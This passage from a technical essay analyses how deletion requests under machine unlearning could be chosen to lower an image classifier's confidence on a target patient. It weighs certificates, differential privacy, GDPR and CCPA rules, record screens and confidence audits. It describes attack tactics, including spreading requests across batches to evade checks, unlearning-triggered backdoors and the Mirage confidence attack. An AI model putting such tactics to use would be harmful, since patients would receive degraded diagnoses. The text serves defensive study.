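None of this shows that exact unlearning protects confidence. Jasiorski and colleagues measured only accuracy, averaged over the whole test set. The drop from 99.02% to 98.72% is a net loss of 30 correct labels on 10,000 test images, but these figures don't measure how confident the model was on the rest. Unlike an attacker who wanted to affect one patient, they chose the 25 digits for their poor logits, not for their similarity to any target input.

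The two sets of results are compatible because retraining can preserve a model's overall accuracy even when deleting a few chosen records changes its confidence on a few inputs. The SISA result supports this for one kind of exact unlearning, but the size of the effect under ordinary retraining is unknown.

### Certificates for neural networks

Guo and colleagues' proof requires a loss with a single lowest point, and the losses of deep networks don't have one. In 2025, Koloskova and colleagues proposed noisy fine-tuning, which certifies unlearning for any network and any loss. The operator first shrinks the weights if they are too large, then trains further on the retained data, limiting the size of each gradient and adding random noise at every step. After enough steps, the noise hides whether training started from the original model or from a retrained one.

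The noise can also ruin the model. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, found that noisy fine-tuning cut a small image network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and 300 more steps of ordinary training didn't restore it. The problem grows with the size of the network, because the length of the random step is about the noise on one weight times the square root of the number of weights. In one of their test networks, which has 4.36 million weights, the step is about 2,090 times as large as the noise on one weight.

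Dolgova and Stich divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time. When they deleted a whole class from CIFAR-10, their method reached 83.37% accuracy on the test images, compared with 86.14% for retraining, and took 0.85 minutes instead of 46.37. These figures make certified unlearning for networks look much more practical, but Dolgova and Stich measured accuracy and whether an observer could detect the deleted data, not calibration.

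The certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure, rather than with a plain retrained model. If the noise distorts both models' confidence equally, the certificate still holds. Dolgova and Stich note that it guarantees that the two models are hard to tell apart, not that either is useful.

Their second change affects the attack more directly. The earlier proof had to cover every possible starting model, so it could not guarantee a good model after only a few noisy steps. If it could, an operator could start with random weights and train a new model faster than retraining allows. Dolgova and Stich therefore replace the worst case with an estimate of how far apart the original and retrained models are. They define Δ(ρ) as the smallest bound on the distance between the two sets of weights that holds with probability at least 1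 − ρ, and use it to decide how much noise to add.

To estimate this distance, they trained ten pairs of models, using the same random starting weights and data order within each pair. One model in each pair was trained on all the data, and the other without a random 10% of the records or without an entire class, depending on the kind of deletion they wanted to cover. They then took a conservative value from the measured distances, such as a high percentile. They say the operator should repeat the estimate if the pattern of deletions changes substantially.

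An attacker's requests differ in pattern from random deletions, whose effects partly cancel in the weights, just as they do in a single logit. If deleting any record moved the weights by the same small distance, deleting 5,000 at random, a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set, would typically move them √5,000, or about 71, times that distance. An attacker whose records all pushed in the same direction could move the weights just as far with about 71 deletions. The attacker would need more deletions because real effects wouldn't line up perfectly, but could need fewer by choosing records with unusually large effects. An estimate based on deleting whole classes would allow for a larger shift in the weights, because records from one class probably push in similar directions.

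If the attacker's batch moves the weights further than the estimate allows, the operator adds too little noise and the stated epsilon and delta may no longer hold. Dolgova and Stich didn't test deletions chosen by an attacker, so we don't know how often this would happen. Their proof lets the operator recalculate the guarantee later for a larger distance without repeating the unlearning. But measuring the distance for a suspicious batch requires training a model without that batch, which is the retraining the operator wanted to avoid. Even a valid certificate wouldn't prevent the change that retraining without the batch would cause.

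### Is removal all that unlearning promises?

A defender of these methods can reply that they work as intended. People asked that their records no longer influence the model, and the operator complied. If the model is less confident about a mole once those records are gone, part of its earlier confidence came from data the operator no longer has the right to use. *Machine Unlearning* defines success only by the distribution of the resulting models, and explicitly leaves repairing damage from malicious training data out of scope.

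The reply is right about the definitions, since the attack on confidence doesn't break a certificate or expose a mistake in a proof. But the retrained model may still be unsafe to use. A clinic's threshold of 0.7 depends on the confidence being reasonably accurate, and no definition of unlearning requires that. The proofs behind certified unlearning therefore don't give an operator a security guarantee.

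Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, arguing that perfect retraining can itself harm people who never asked for deletion. They study harm to privacy, not confidence. In their simplest example, an operator publishes the median of people's data. If the values are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the median is 40. Alice, whose value is 50, asks for deletion. The operator then publishes 30, using the lower of the two middle values as the median. This reveals the value of someone who did not ask for deletion, which Alice could not have learned from the first median.

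They acknowledge that an exact median reveals someone's value even without deletions, so they also give an example where the published number looks harmless. The operator publishes roughly how many values appear in the data a number of times that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An attacker owns many copies of every value, always a multiple of three. Deleting two copies of a value leaves the attacker's copies with a remainder of 1. The value is then counted only if another person also holds it, which brings the total's remainder to 2.

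The attacker does this for a chosen group of values and learns roughly how many of them other people hold. After repeating this for enough groups, the attacker can reconstruct most of those people's data. This version requires the attacker to own far more records than everyone else combined, but Cohen and colleagues prove that for a more elaborate task, very few records are enough to reconstruct almost the whole dataset. That task could be solved privately if nobody ever asked for a deletion.

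These tasks are artificial, and the result doesn't show that an ordinary image classifier would leak its data in this way. But it contradicts the common assumption that nobody else can be worse off if unlearning matches retraining. The definition Cohen and colleagues propose protects the remaining people's privacy but doesn't restrict changes in confidence, so meeting it wouldn't stop this attack either.

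In *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026) treat matching retraining as keeping answers up to date with the surviving data, and privacy as a separate requirement on what the whole series of answers reveals. By the same reasoning, an operator who needs the model's confidence to stay reliable after deletions has to make that a separate requirement too.

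### Limiting the influence of every record

Of the guarantees discussed here, only differential privacy limits the retraining change. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one record has only a limited effect on the probability of every possible outcome. The inequalities have the same form as those for certified removal, but they compare training on the full data, which produces the original model, with training on the data minus one record.

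Let *P*<sub>O</sub>(*T*) be the probability that training on the full data produces a model in the set *T*. After *k* deletions, we can apply the guarantee *k* times in a row:

$$P_R(T) \le e^{k\epsilon}\,P_O(T) + \frac{e^{k\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

This holds for any *k* records, including those an attacker would choose. But the limit grows exponentially with the number of deletions. Suppose a model trained on the full data would have a 0.01 probability of giving a mole a confidence below 0.7. The table shows the highest that probability could be after retraining under the guarantee, for an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta small enough to ignore.

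| Deletions | Highest probability of falling below 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 0.074 |
| 30 | 0.201 |
| 40 | 0.546 |
| 45 | 0.900 |

These are upper limits, so the real probability could be much lower. An epsilon of 0.1 is also strict. At an epsilon of 1, the limit reaches 0.546 after four deletions and exceeds 1 after the fifth, so it no longer rules anything out.

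A certificate for the unlearning method can then limit the approximation gap, so the two guarantees together limit the whole shift. After twenty deletions, retraining puts the mole below the threshold with probability at most 0.074. If the operator uses a certified method with an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.01 for the whole batch, the probability for the unlearned model is at most 1.65 × 0.074 + 0.01, or about 0.13.

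If training is differentially private, the operator can also leave the model unchanged after a deletion request. Guo and colleagues point out that this already satisfies the definition of certified removal, and *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) includes the option in its account of the work by Sekhari and colleagues. Under this option, the attacker's requests would not affect the model's confidence for anyone until the operator next retrained. For a batch of deletions, though, the certificate weakens in the same way as in the table.

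*Machine Unlearning* rejects this approach because a differentially private model still contains a small contribution from every record, and forgetting requires that contribution to be zero. The disagreement is over whether "removed" means that a record has no influence or that nobody can detect its influence. An operator who takes the stricter view has to update or retrain the model, and then the growing limit in the table applies.

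Differential privacy also reduces accuracy. Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose significant accuracy, even when epsilon is large. Limiting the influence of every record also limits what the model can learn from rare cases, which have few similar records. Such a model might be less certain about an unusual lesion than an ordinary model would be after an attack. The operator would then send more of those patients to a dermatologist, even if no one ever submitted a malicious request.

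## What may an operator check before carrying out a deletion request?

An operator may check who is asking, whether the operator holds that person's record, and whether the law entitles them to have it erased. The law allows refusal in only a few circumstances, and none clearly covers a genuine record that an attacker chose for its effect on someone else's diagnosis. Technical checks can catch altered copies and some planted records. To catch genuine records chosen for their combined effect, the operator has to estimate how deleting the whole batch would change the model.

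### Grounds, deadlines and refusals

In Europe, the main rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016). Its Article 17 gives a person the right to erasure if at least one of six grounds applies:

- The operator no longer needs the data.
- The person withdraws the consent that the operator relied on, and no other legal basis remains.
- The person objects to the processing, and the operator has no overriding reason to continue.
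- The operator processed the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires the operator to erase the data.
- The operator collected the data from a child through an online service.

Article 17 also has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal duties and public tasks, public health, legal claims, and research or archiving that erasure would seriously impair, but not for damage to a commercial model's reliability. A hospital running a study might therefore keep a record that an app developer has to erase.

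The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national regulators. According to its practical guide *Respect individuals’ rights*, the operator has one month to respond to a request. It can take two more months if the request is too complex, but it must tell the person within the first month. Article 12 of the GDPR (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) allows the extension for the "complexity and number of the requests". Suspicion of an attack isn't listed as a reason.

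If the operator has reasonable doubts about a requester's identity, it can ask for more information to confirm it. This stops impostors from deleting other people's records and makes fake accounts harder to run, but it doesn't prevent real people from requesting the deletion of their own records.

The operator can charge a fee or refuse if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but it has to prove that. In January 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-416/23 that a large number of requests is excessive only if there is also an abusive intention. The case concerned complaints to a regulator, but the GDPR uses the same words for requests to operators. If an attacker recruits twenty people who each ask once, the operator sees no repetition and has little evidence of intent.

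The EU may change this rule. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would let operators refuse a person's request for a copy of their data if the person is abusing the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Operators would still have to prove abuse, but only to a "reasonable level", according to an analysis on Mondaq. Regulators wanted the test to depend on abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

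The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), under that position a request could be excessive if the operator shows abusive intent, for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the operator. The attack on confidence doesn't fit that example well, because each request can come from a different person and the intended victim may be a patient rather than the operator. The proposal isn't law yet. On 24 November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its own position.

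California's Consumer Privacy Act lets people ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them. The business can verify their identity and has 45 days to respond, with one possible 45-day extension. It can refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests if it can justify the refusal. The act also has exceptions, including some for security and research, and excludes much of the medical information that other laws protect.

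### Does erasing a record mean changing the model?

Neither the GDPR nor the California act specifies what an operator must do to a model trained on an erased record. People can dispute what counts as erasure even for paper records. In a case about a baptismal register in Ghent, the diocese crossed out a man's details but left them readable, and Belgium's regulator ordered it to erase them. In a non-binding opinion in October 2026, Advocate General Medina, who advises the EU Court, wrote that if erasure is required, the church must obscure the identifying details.

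Whether a deletion request extends to a model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data, according to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model, so the operator could erase the stored record and leave the model unchanged. If the model isn't anonymous, the right to erasure may apply to it, but the opinion doesn't give a method for removing one person's influence. The EDPB's 2025 enforcement project examined how organisations handle erasure requests, including how they apply the conditions and exceptions.

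California amended its Consumer Privacy Act in 2024 to clarify that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. This description covers a language model that can recite someone's address, but it may not cover a classifier that can only return one of seven diagnoses.

This uncertainty matters for security because an operator that only has to erase the stored record can leave the model unchanged until its next scheduled training run. This delays the change that retraining causes but doesn't prevent it.

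The Council's position could also make it harder for people who never gave consent to have their data erased. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, citing the privacy group noyb, describes a new article that would presume companies training AI have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data. One of the grounds for erasure in Article 17 fails when the operator has an overriding reason to continue using the data.

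### Is the record genuine?

The simplest technical check is whether the record was in the training set. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, tested ways to do this when the user submits a copy of an image. An honest user's copy may differ slightly from the original because software compressed it again, so the check has to tolerate small differences. To imitate honest users, they re-saved 100 CIFAR-10 images as JPEGs at various quality settings, then compared these with altered images designed to ruin the model.

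For operators that can't keep the images, the researchers tried four kinds of image hash, short codes that stay similar when an image changes slightly. They also tried LPIPS, which uses a neural network to compare images. They scored each check by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random malicious image as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

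When the attacker could alter the images freely, most checks scored above 0.7. When the attacker kept the changes small, many scored well below 0.5, which means the malicious images were closer to the originals than the honest copies were. LPIPS had been highly effective against unrestricted changes but was the worst check against small ones. Measuring the distance between pixels, which requires the stored images, also failed. An operator could insist on an exact match, but would then reject requests from honest people who had re-saved their photographs.

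A better approach is to use the submitted copy only to find the stored original, which the operator then deletes. Huang and colleagues propose this for operators that keep their training data, and it stops attacks that rely on altered copies. A similarity search could still return someone else's photograph, so the operator should also confirm that the record belongs to the person asking.

Language models need a different version of this check, because their operators may not have access to the training text. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks the user only for a name or short description of the person to forget. The system questions the model repeatedly about that person and builds the forget set from details that recur in the answers. A user can't insert altered text into such a request, but the deletion can still damage related knowledge.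 With one unlearning method, the model's score on questions about the person fell from 0.68 to 0.33, but its score on related facts it should have kept also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40.

Even genuine records can do a lot of damage if an attacker chooses them well. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of genuine images for each size they tested and unlearned each set with gradient ascent. For sets of ten, the model's error rate on the remaining training images was typically 3.8%, but the most harmful set raised it to 30.9%. Gradient ascent is a crude method, so much of that damage may be approximation gap, but they report that exact unlearning was also sensitive to the choice of images when the sets were large. They measured errors in the predicted labels, not confidence.

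### Does the model find the record hard?

An operator can also look for records that seem out of place. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early screen of this kind for camouflaged poisoning, in which an attacker uses correctly labelled records to hide the effect of poisoned ones, then has the correctly labelled records deleted. The two sets have opposing effects on the model, which makes both hard to fit.

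The screen measures the model's uncertainty about a record by its Gini impurity:

$$1-\sum_{c} p_c^2$$

Here *p*<sub>c</sub> is the probability the model gives to label *c*. With two labels, a record classified at 99% confidence has an impurity of 0.02, and one classified at 60% has an impurity of 0.48. The operator rejects any request whose impurity is above a chosen threshold.

On a single model, the screen worked well. For one of the two types of backdoor, it separated planted records from clean ones perfectly in 12 of 20 tests. Splitting the data into shards made the screen less accurate, because each smaller model could fit the planted records more easily. With five shards, its AUROC for the other type of backdoor fell by an average of 0.145. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second screen, which measures how much the shard models disagree about a record and had an average AUROC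 of 0.812.

These screens target planted records and would probably do worse against genuine ones. In the earlier example, each record the attacker deleted had a 60% probability of being benign, so the screen might flag its impurity of 0.48. But the attacker could choose benign records that the model classifies at 90%, with an impurity of only 0.18. The error on each would be a quarter as large, so the attacker would need about four times as many records, or records with four times the overlap. Deep networks often fit nearly all their training records with high confidence, so impurity would do little to distinguish the attacker's records from the rest.

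A high impurity isn't evidence of bad intent. A model may fit a patient's record poorly because their lesion is unusual, and Article 17 doesn't make their right to erasure depend on how well a model fits their data.

### What ordinary requests look like

Zhang and colleagues tested their screens on equal numbers of planted records and clean records picked at random. Real requests won't arrive in those proportions, and honest people won't make them at random. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, point out that requests will depend on what people want, who they know and what their data contain.

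Researchers have modelled several motives for deletion requests. Someone who doesn't want a model to give correct information about them would delete a record that the model fits well. Someone worried about privacy would delete a record if an outsider could tell that the model was trained on it, and such records are often unusual. Someone who thinks their data are valuable might delete a record that adds a lot to the model's accuracy. A check that flags records the model finds hard to fit would tend to pass the first person's honest request and flag the second person's equally honest one.

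To compare these motives, Cianfarani and Cohen trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, then removed 9,000 of them and retrained. Accuracy was 83.2% after random deletion and 81.6% after deletion of the images estimated at the start to be most valuable. The other two motives also brought accuracy below 84%. An operator can therefore learn little from accuracy about why people asked for deletion. Cianfarani and Cohen didn't measure confidence, and they modelled these motives rather than observing real requests, so there is not yet a baseline for a filter to use.

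Coordination among requesters is also a poor sign of an attack. In one of their examples, the members of a romance writers' guild vote to have all their books removed from a language model. The operator would receive requests to delete many similar records at once, as it would from an attacker targeting one kind of input. Other researchers call it a "data strike" when people withhold their data together to pressure a company.

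### What would the whole batch do?

The operator can estimate how a batch of deletions would affect the model before applying it, without guessing at motives. For a simple model, the operator can use the influence formula from earlier to predict how each logit would change for a large set of test cases, then compare those changes with the effect of random batches of the same size. This check can catch a batch of genuine records that an attacker chose for their combined effect.

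In the earlier example, twenty random deletions typically shifted a logit by 0.13, and the attacker's twenty shifted it by 2.6. If random shifts follow a normal distribution, the largest shift among 10,000 test cases would be about four times the typical one, or 0.54. A shift of 2.6 would stand out, as long as the test cases included the targeted mole or one much like it. The operator doesn't know the target, so it needs test cases from across the full range of patients it serves.

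An attacker can get around a check on each batch by spreading the requests out. Suppose each batch has twenty deletions, two of them the attacker's. Those two shift the mole's logit by only 0.26, which looks ordinary. After nine batches, the total shift is 2.34, and the model's confidence has fallen from 95.3% to 65.9%. The operator should also compare each new model with a fixed earlier one. Over 180 random deletions, the largest shift among the test cases would be about 1.6, so 2.34 would still be noticeable.

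Because the influence formula is unreliable for deep networks, the operator of a deep network may have to carry out the deletions on a copy of the model and test the copy before releasing it.

Collecting requests into batches also limits what an attacker can learn from the model between deletions. When Cianfarani and Cohen let their simulated requester reassess the value of the remaining images after every 1,000 deletions, accuracy fell to 62.7%, compared with 81.6% when it fixed the order in advance. They also proved that when the operator retrains from scratch, the best possible attacker who knows all the training data gains nothing from seeing the intermediate models, because that attacker can work out the best set to delete beforehand. Batching therefore mainly hinders attackers with limited knowledge or computing power.

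The deadlines leave some room for this. If an operator processes requests every 14 days and needs 10 days for testing and unlearning, nobody waits more than 24 days. But the GDPR requires action "without undue delay", so an operator that routinely uses the whole month should be able to explain why.

Some researchers doubt that these checks can be enough. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) plant a weak hidden signal across several classes during training, then activate it by requesting the deletion of unaltered records. They believe no defence can fully prevent such attacks, because filters look for anomalies and legitimate records don't have any. They don't prove this, and an operator might catch their planted signal before training. The attack on confidence plants nothing, so their argument is even stronger there for filters that check single records.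 It is weaker for estimates for a whole batch, which don't require any record to look odd.

Even if such an estimate gave a reliable warning, the operator couldn't refuse one person's request because of what others in the batch asked for, since each person may have a valid right to erasure. The warning would still be a reason to investigate and to prepare the model for the loss of those records.

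### The cost of delaying an honest person

If attacks are rare, most of the people a filter flags will be honest. Suppose an operator receives 10,000 requests a year, of which 20 are malicious, and its filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 18 malicious requests and 499 honest ones, so only 3.5% of the flagged requests will be malicious.

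Each of those 499 people has to wait while the operator keeps using data it may no longer have a right to use. If their data are unusual because they have a rare condition or belong to a group with few training records, the filter will repeatedly delay the same kinds of people. The operator also takes a legal risk, since violating people's rights under the GDPR can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

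An operator could also use a filter as an excuse to refuse legitimate deletion requests. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects to the Digital Omnibus on similar grounds. It argues that letting companies refuse access requests over claimed abuse would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing and discrimination.

The operator can reduce the harm by taking the record out of ordinary use at once and delaying only the change to the model while it investigates. This protects the person from some further uses of their data, but whether it satisfies the law depends on whether the model itself contains personal data, which is unsettled.

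### Could one attacker control enough records?

The number of records an attacker must control depends mostly on how the operator collects its data. In the earlier example, it took 17 deletions to push the model's confidence about the mole below the threshold. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 training records are similar enough to the mole to be useful. If the attacker's records are scattered at random, the attacker must control about 170 of them, or 17% of the training set, to have 17 useful ones. An attacker who can contribute photographs that resemble the mole needs only 17. With 50,000 training records and the same proportions, each deletion has a fiftieth of the effect, so the attacker needs about 8,500 randomly scattered records or 850 that resemble the mole.

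A clinic that trains on its own verified patients is a difficult target, because each patient usually contributes only a few photographs and can't choose what their skin looks like. An app that accepts photographs from anyone is a much easier target. Zhang and colleagues similarly assume that a malicious user can plausibly control a small part of a crowdsourced training set. Identity checks help if the operator makes them when people contribute data, because an attacker would then need a separate identity for each account.

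The attacker could also use other people's requests. California lets people appoint an agent to submit deletion requests for them, so a dishonest agent with thousands of clients could choose whose requests to send first, and every request would be genuine. An operator could watch for agents whose clients' records cluster around one kind of input, but an honest agent for a patients' group would produce the same pattern.

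A group of requesters can do more damage if they know what other people contributed. Cianfarani and Cohen illustrate this with a model that memorises labels and guesses only when it has no record left from a group. Two groups each make up half the population, and the requesters can delete about half the training records. Requesters who know which group is smaller in the training data can delete all of its records with probability 3/4, while those who have to guess succeed with probability 1/2. Deleting a whole group raises the error rate by 25 points, so the expected increase is 18.75 points with that knowledge and 12.5 without it.

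Rare conditions need the most protection. If a training set contains only a dozen photographs of an unusual lesion, deletion requests from a few patients could remove most of what the model learned about it, whether or not those patients mean harm.

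## Could an audit of confidence detect the attack?

An operator could probably detect a large attack on confidence by comparing the model's outputs on the same inputs before and after unlearning, provided some of those inputs resemble the attacker's targets. The attack can go undetected if the operator checks only accuracy, mean confidence and overall ECE. Nobody appears to have published a test of any audit against the attack by Qian and colleagues, so this answer is based on calculation and on research into related problems.

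### Why overall figures can miss it

Suppose an operator tests its model on 10,000 cases, and an attack lowers the confidence on 100 of them from 95% to 60% without changing any label. Accuracy stays the same, and mean confidence falls by 0.01 × 0.35, or 0.0035. As calculated earlier, the ECE can change by at most 0.02. If the model's label is right in all 100 cases, the ECE can change by at most 0.01 × (0.05 + 0.40), or 0.0045, because each case added a gap of 0.05 to its old bin and adds 0.40 to its new one.

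The attack can even improve the ECE. Suppose the bin that receives the 100 cases already held 900 others, with a mean confidence of 64% and an accuracy of 58%, so the model was overconfident by 6 points. Adding 100 correct predictions at 60% confidence brings the bin's mean confidence to 63.6% and its accuracy to 62.2%, which narrows the gap to 1.4 points. The overall ECE falls by about 0.004, so the model looks better calibrated, although a clinic with a threshold of 0.7 now refers 100 patients needlessly.

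An audit that checks mean confidence can also miss the attack. An attacker can leave the mean unchanged by raising the confidence on some cases and lowering it on others, as happened to the two patients in the opening example.

### An audit, step by step

The following audit is a design inferred from the published evidence, not a tested product.

1. Before unlearning, the operator runs the current model on a private reference set and saves the probability of every label for every case.
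2. The operator carries out the deletions on a copy of the model, runs the copy on the same cases, and calculates how far the confidence and the margin moved in each one.
3. It repeats the calculation for the reference cases most similar to the forget set, because unlearning does the most damage near the deleted records.
4. It unlearns several random batches of the same size, each time starting from the original model and using the same method, and measures the shifts they cause.
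5. If it can afford to, it retrains the model several times without the forget set and compares the unlearned copy with the results.

The reference cases have to come from outside the training data. Dolgova and Stich proved that an unlearned model can match a retrained one on the retained records and still give new inputs the wrong confidence. The deleted records would be a poor reference too, because unlearning should change the model's confidence on them. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) examined a model before and after it unlearned a tenth of its training images. Before unlearning, the model's confidence had the same distribution on those images as on the retained images. Afterward, the distribution shifted toward the one for test images, which the model had never been trained on.

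The reference set also has to be large or well chosen. If an attack affects one patient in 10,000, a random reference set of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing nobody like that patient. Tripling the set lowers the chance to 5%. Deliberately adding cases of rare conditions takes less work than collecting more cases at random.

Recording the margin helps because confidence changes little near 100%, even when the margin moves a lot. With two labels, a fall in confidence from 99.9% to 99% lowers the logit by 2.3, almost as much as a fall from 95% to 60%. The next batch of deletions could then push the case below the clinic's threshold. The operator should also count how many cases cross the threshold in each direction, because those patients' care would change.

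A concentrated attack is much easier to detect if the operator examines cases near the forget set separately. If the 100 affected cases are all among the 200 reference cases most similar to the deleted records, mean confidence in that group falls by 0.175, which is fifty times the fall across the whole reference set. The operator can measure similarity using the network's internal features, since these may differ considerably between two photographs with similar pixels.

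### What each comparison can detect

The table shows the confidence for one mole in three invented situations. In each, the original model's confidence is 95% and the unlearned model's is 60%.

| Cause of the fall | Confidence after random deletions instead | Confidence after retraining without the batch |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker chose records that the prediction depended on | 94% | 61% |
| The attacker exploited an inaccurate unlearning method | 94% | 93% |
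| The unlearning method damages the model whichever records it removes | 62% | 93% |

Comparing the old and new models shows a 35-point drop in confidence every time but doesn't identify the cause. If deleting random records lowers confidence almost as much, the unlearning method is causing the drop and there may be no attacker. If random deletions barely change confidence, the drop depends on which records are deleted.

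Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one measures only the approximation gap. When the harm comes from losing the records themselves, the two models' results are nearly the same (60% and 61%), so an operator who relied on this comparison alone would approve the model.

Retraining is random, so an audit needs more than one retrained model for comparison. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten models without the forgotten data, using different random seeds, and used the differences among them as a reference range. They treat a result outside the range as evidence that unlearning hasn't matched retraining, but they don't treat a result inside it as proof of forgetting. Their experiments deleted whole classes and compared the networks' internal representations, not their confidence.

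An operator could apply the same idea to confidence by taking the lowest and highest values that ten retrained models give each case. Even a correct eleventh retraining would fall outside this range in about 2 out of 11 cases, or 18%, because each of the eleven models is as likely as any other to give the lowest value, and the same is true of the highest. Among 200 cases near the forget set, about 36 would fall outside by chance. The count would vary a lot from one retraining to the next, since the model's confidence in similar cases tends to rise or fall together. The operator can estimate that variation by comparing each of the ten models with the range of the other nine.

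Random batches allow a simpler test. The operator scores each batch by the average size of the shift among the 200 reference cases closest to it. When one real batch is compared with 19 random ones, an honest batch that resembles a random one has a 5% chance of scoring highest. The operator has to select the 200 closest cases separately for each batch, because otherwise the random deletions would be far from the cases being measured and would look harmless.

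Real deletion requests aren't random, so an honest batch can also score highest. Comparing that batch with random batches of similar records would show whether its score is unusual even among them.

### Tests that need the right diagnosis

A change in confidence can be an improvement. Suppose the model was right in 60% of the cases near the forget set but had an average confidence of 90%. If deletions lower the average to 65%, the model has become better calibrated. The operator needs cases with confirmed diagnoses to tell damage from improvement.

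An audit can use the local calibration gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy within the group. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. The attack doesn't change the predicted labels, so the group's accuracy stays the same and any change in the gap comes from confidence. As long as the labels stay the same, the operator can measure accuracy once and then track the gap from the model's confidence, without new diagnoses.

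The operator can also calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) within the group, allowing for chance. For 69 predictions at 80% confidence, chance alone produces an average gap of about 3.8 points between confidence and accuracy.

For systems that use conformal prediction, the operator can check how often the label sets for nearby cases contain the true diagnosis. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the intended coverage and *p*<sub>1</sub> the lower coverage that the test should detect. The number of labelled cases needed is roughly

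$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

The two *z* values set the error rates. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, they are 1.645 and 0.842. To detect a fall from 90% to 80%,

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.3+0.842\times 0.4}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

The formula slightly underestimates the number of cases needed because the number of misses has to be a whole number. With 69 cases, the operator could raise an alarm at 12 or more misses. That threshold gives a false alarm 4% of the time and detects the fall 75% of the time, so a few more cases would be sensible.

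Labelling 69 cases is manageable if the operator can search for patients in the affected group. If the group makes up 1% of patients, a random sample would need about 6,900 labelled cases to include 69 of them. Detecting a smaller fall, such as from 90% to 87%, takes about 670 labelled cases from the group.

Overall coverage is a much weaker check than local coverage. Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay (2025) note in *Conformal Unlearning* that the coverage guarantee comes from the calibration procedure and holds whatever the model's weights are. If the operator recalibrates after the deletions, overall coverage returns to 90% even if the attack succeeded. The sets for other patients can make up for a group whose sets often miss the true diagnosis.

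Checking coverage can also miss underconfidence. When the operator adds labels until their probabilities reach a set total, as in the earlier skin-lesion example, underconfidence makes the sets larger, and larger sets contain the true diagnosis more often. The operator can detect this by comparing the size of the sets before and after unlearning, which doesn't require knowing the true diagnoses. Another common method includes every label whose probability is above a fixed cut-off. Underconfidence then lowers coverage, because with a cut-off of 30%, for example, a model whose top diagnosis falls from 92% to 28% returns an empty set.

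### Repeated audits and false alarms

An operator that processes deletions every two weeks runs 26 audits a year. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the audits are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1-0.95^{26} \approx 74\%$$

To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5%, the operator would have to limit each audit's false-alarm rate to 0.19%. The comparison with random deletions would then need 519 random batches instead of 19, and the coverage test would need about 145 labelled cases instead of 69.

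An easier option is to run a second test on fresh cases. If the operator acts only when both tests raise an alarm, and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of both raising a false alarm is 0.25%, which adds up to about 6% over a year. But if each test detects a real fall 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time. An operator who worries more about missed cancers than about unnecessary investigations might accept more false alarms.

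If an audit tests 10,000 reference cases separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 500 would look suspicious after an ordinary deletion. Running several kinds of test in each audit adds more false alarms. The operator can avoid this by ranking whole batches by a single score chosen in advance. Attackers may also adapt to an audit they know about.

### A tested defence against dishonest providers

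The closest tested audit addresses a threat mentioned in the first section, in which a model provider lowers confidence for chosen people to deny them service. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) introduces both the attack and the audit.

The Mirage attack starts with an ordinary model that the provider has calibrated. The provider then trains it further. For most inputs, the training target is still the right label. For inputs in the chosen region, the target gives every label nearly the same probability, with a small bonus for the right one. In the main CIFAR-100 experiment, the model sorted images into 20 broad categories, and the attack lowered its confidence only on willow trees. The bonus was 0.15, and the 20 categories shared the remaining 0.85 equally, so the target probability was 19.25% for the right label and 4.25% for each of the others. The model would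 still name the right category, but its confidence would be below any ordinary threshold for accepting a prediction.

The experiments also covered simulated data, photographs of faces, loan repayments and incomes. The last column shows the gap between accuracy and confidence in the bin where the attack placed its targets.

| Data | Share targeted | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Gap in the targeted bin |
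|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points | 5.31% | 97.62%, 97.58% | 0.033, 0.091 | 0.372 |
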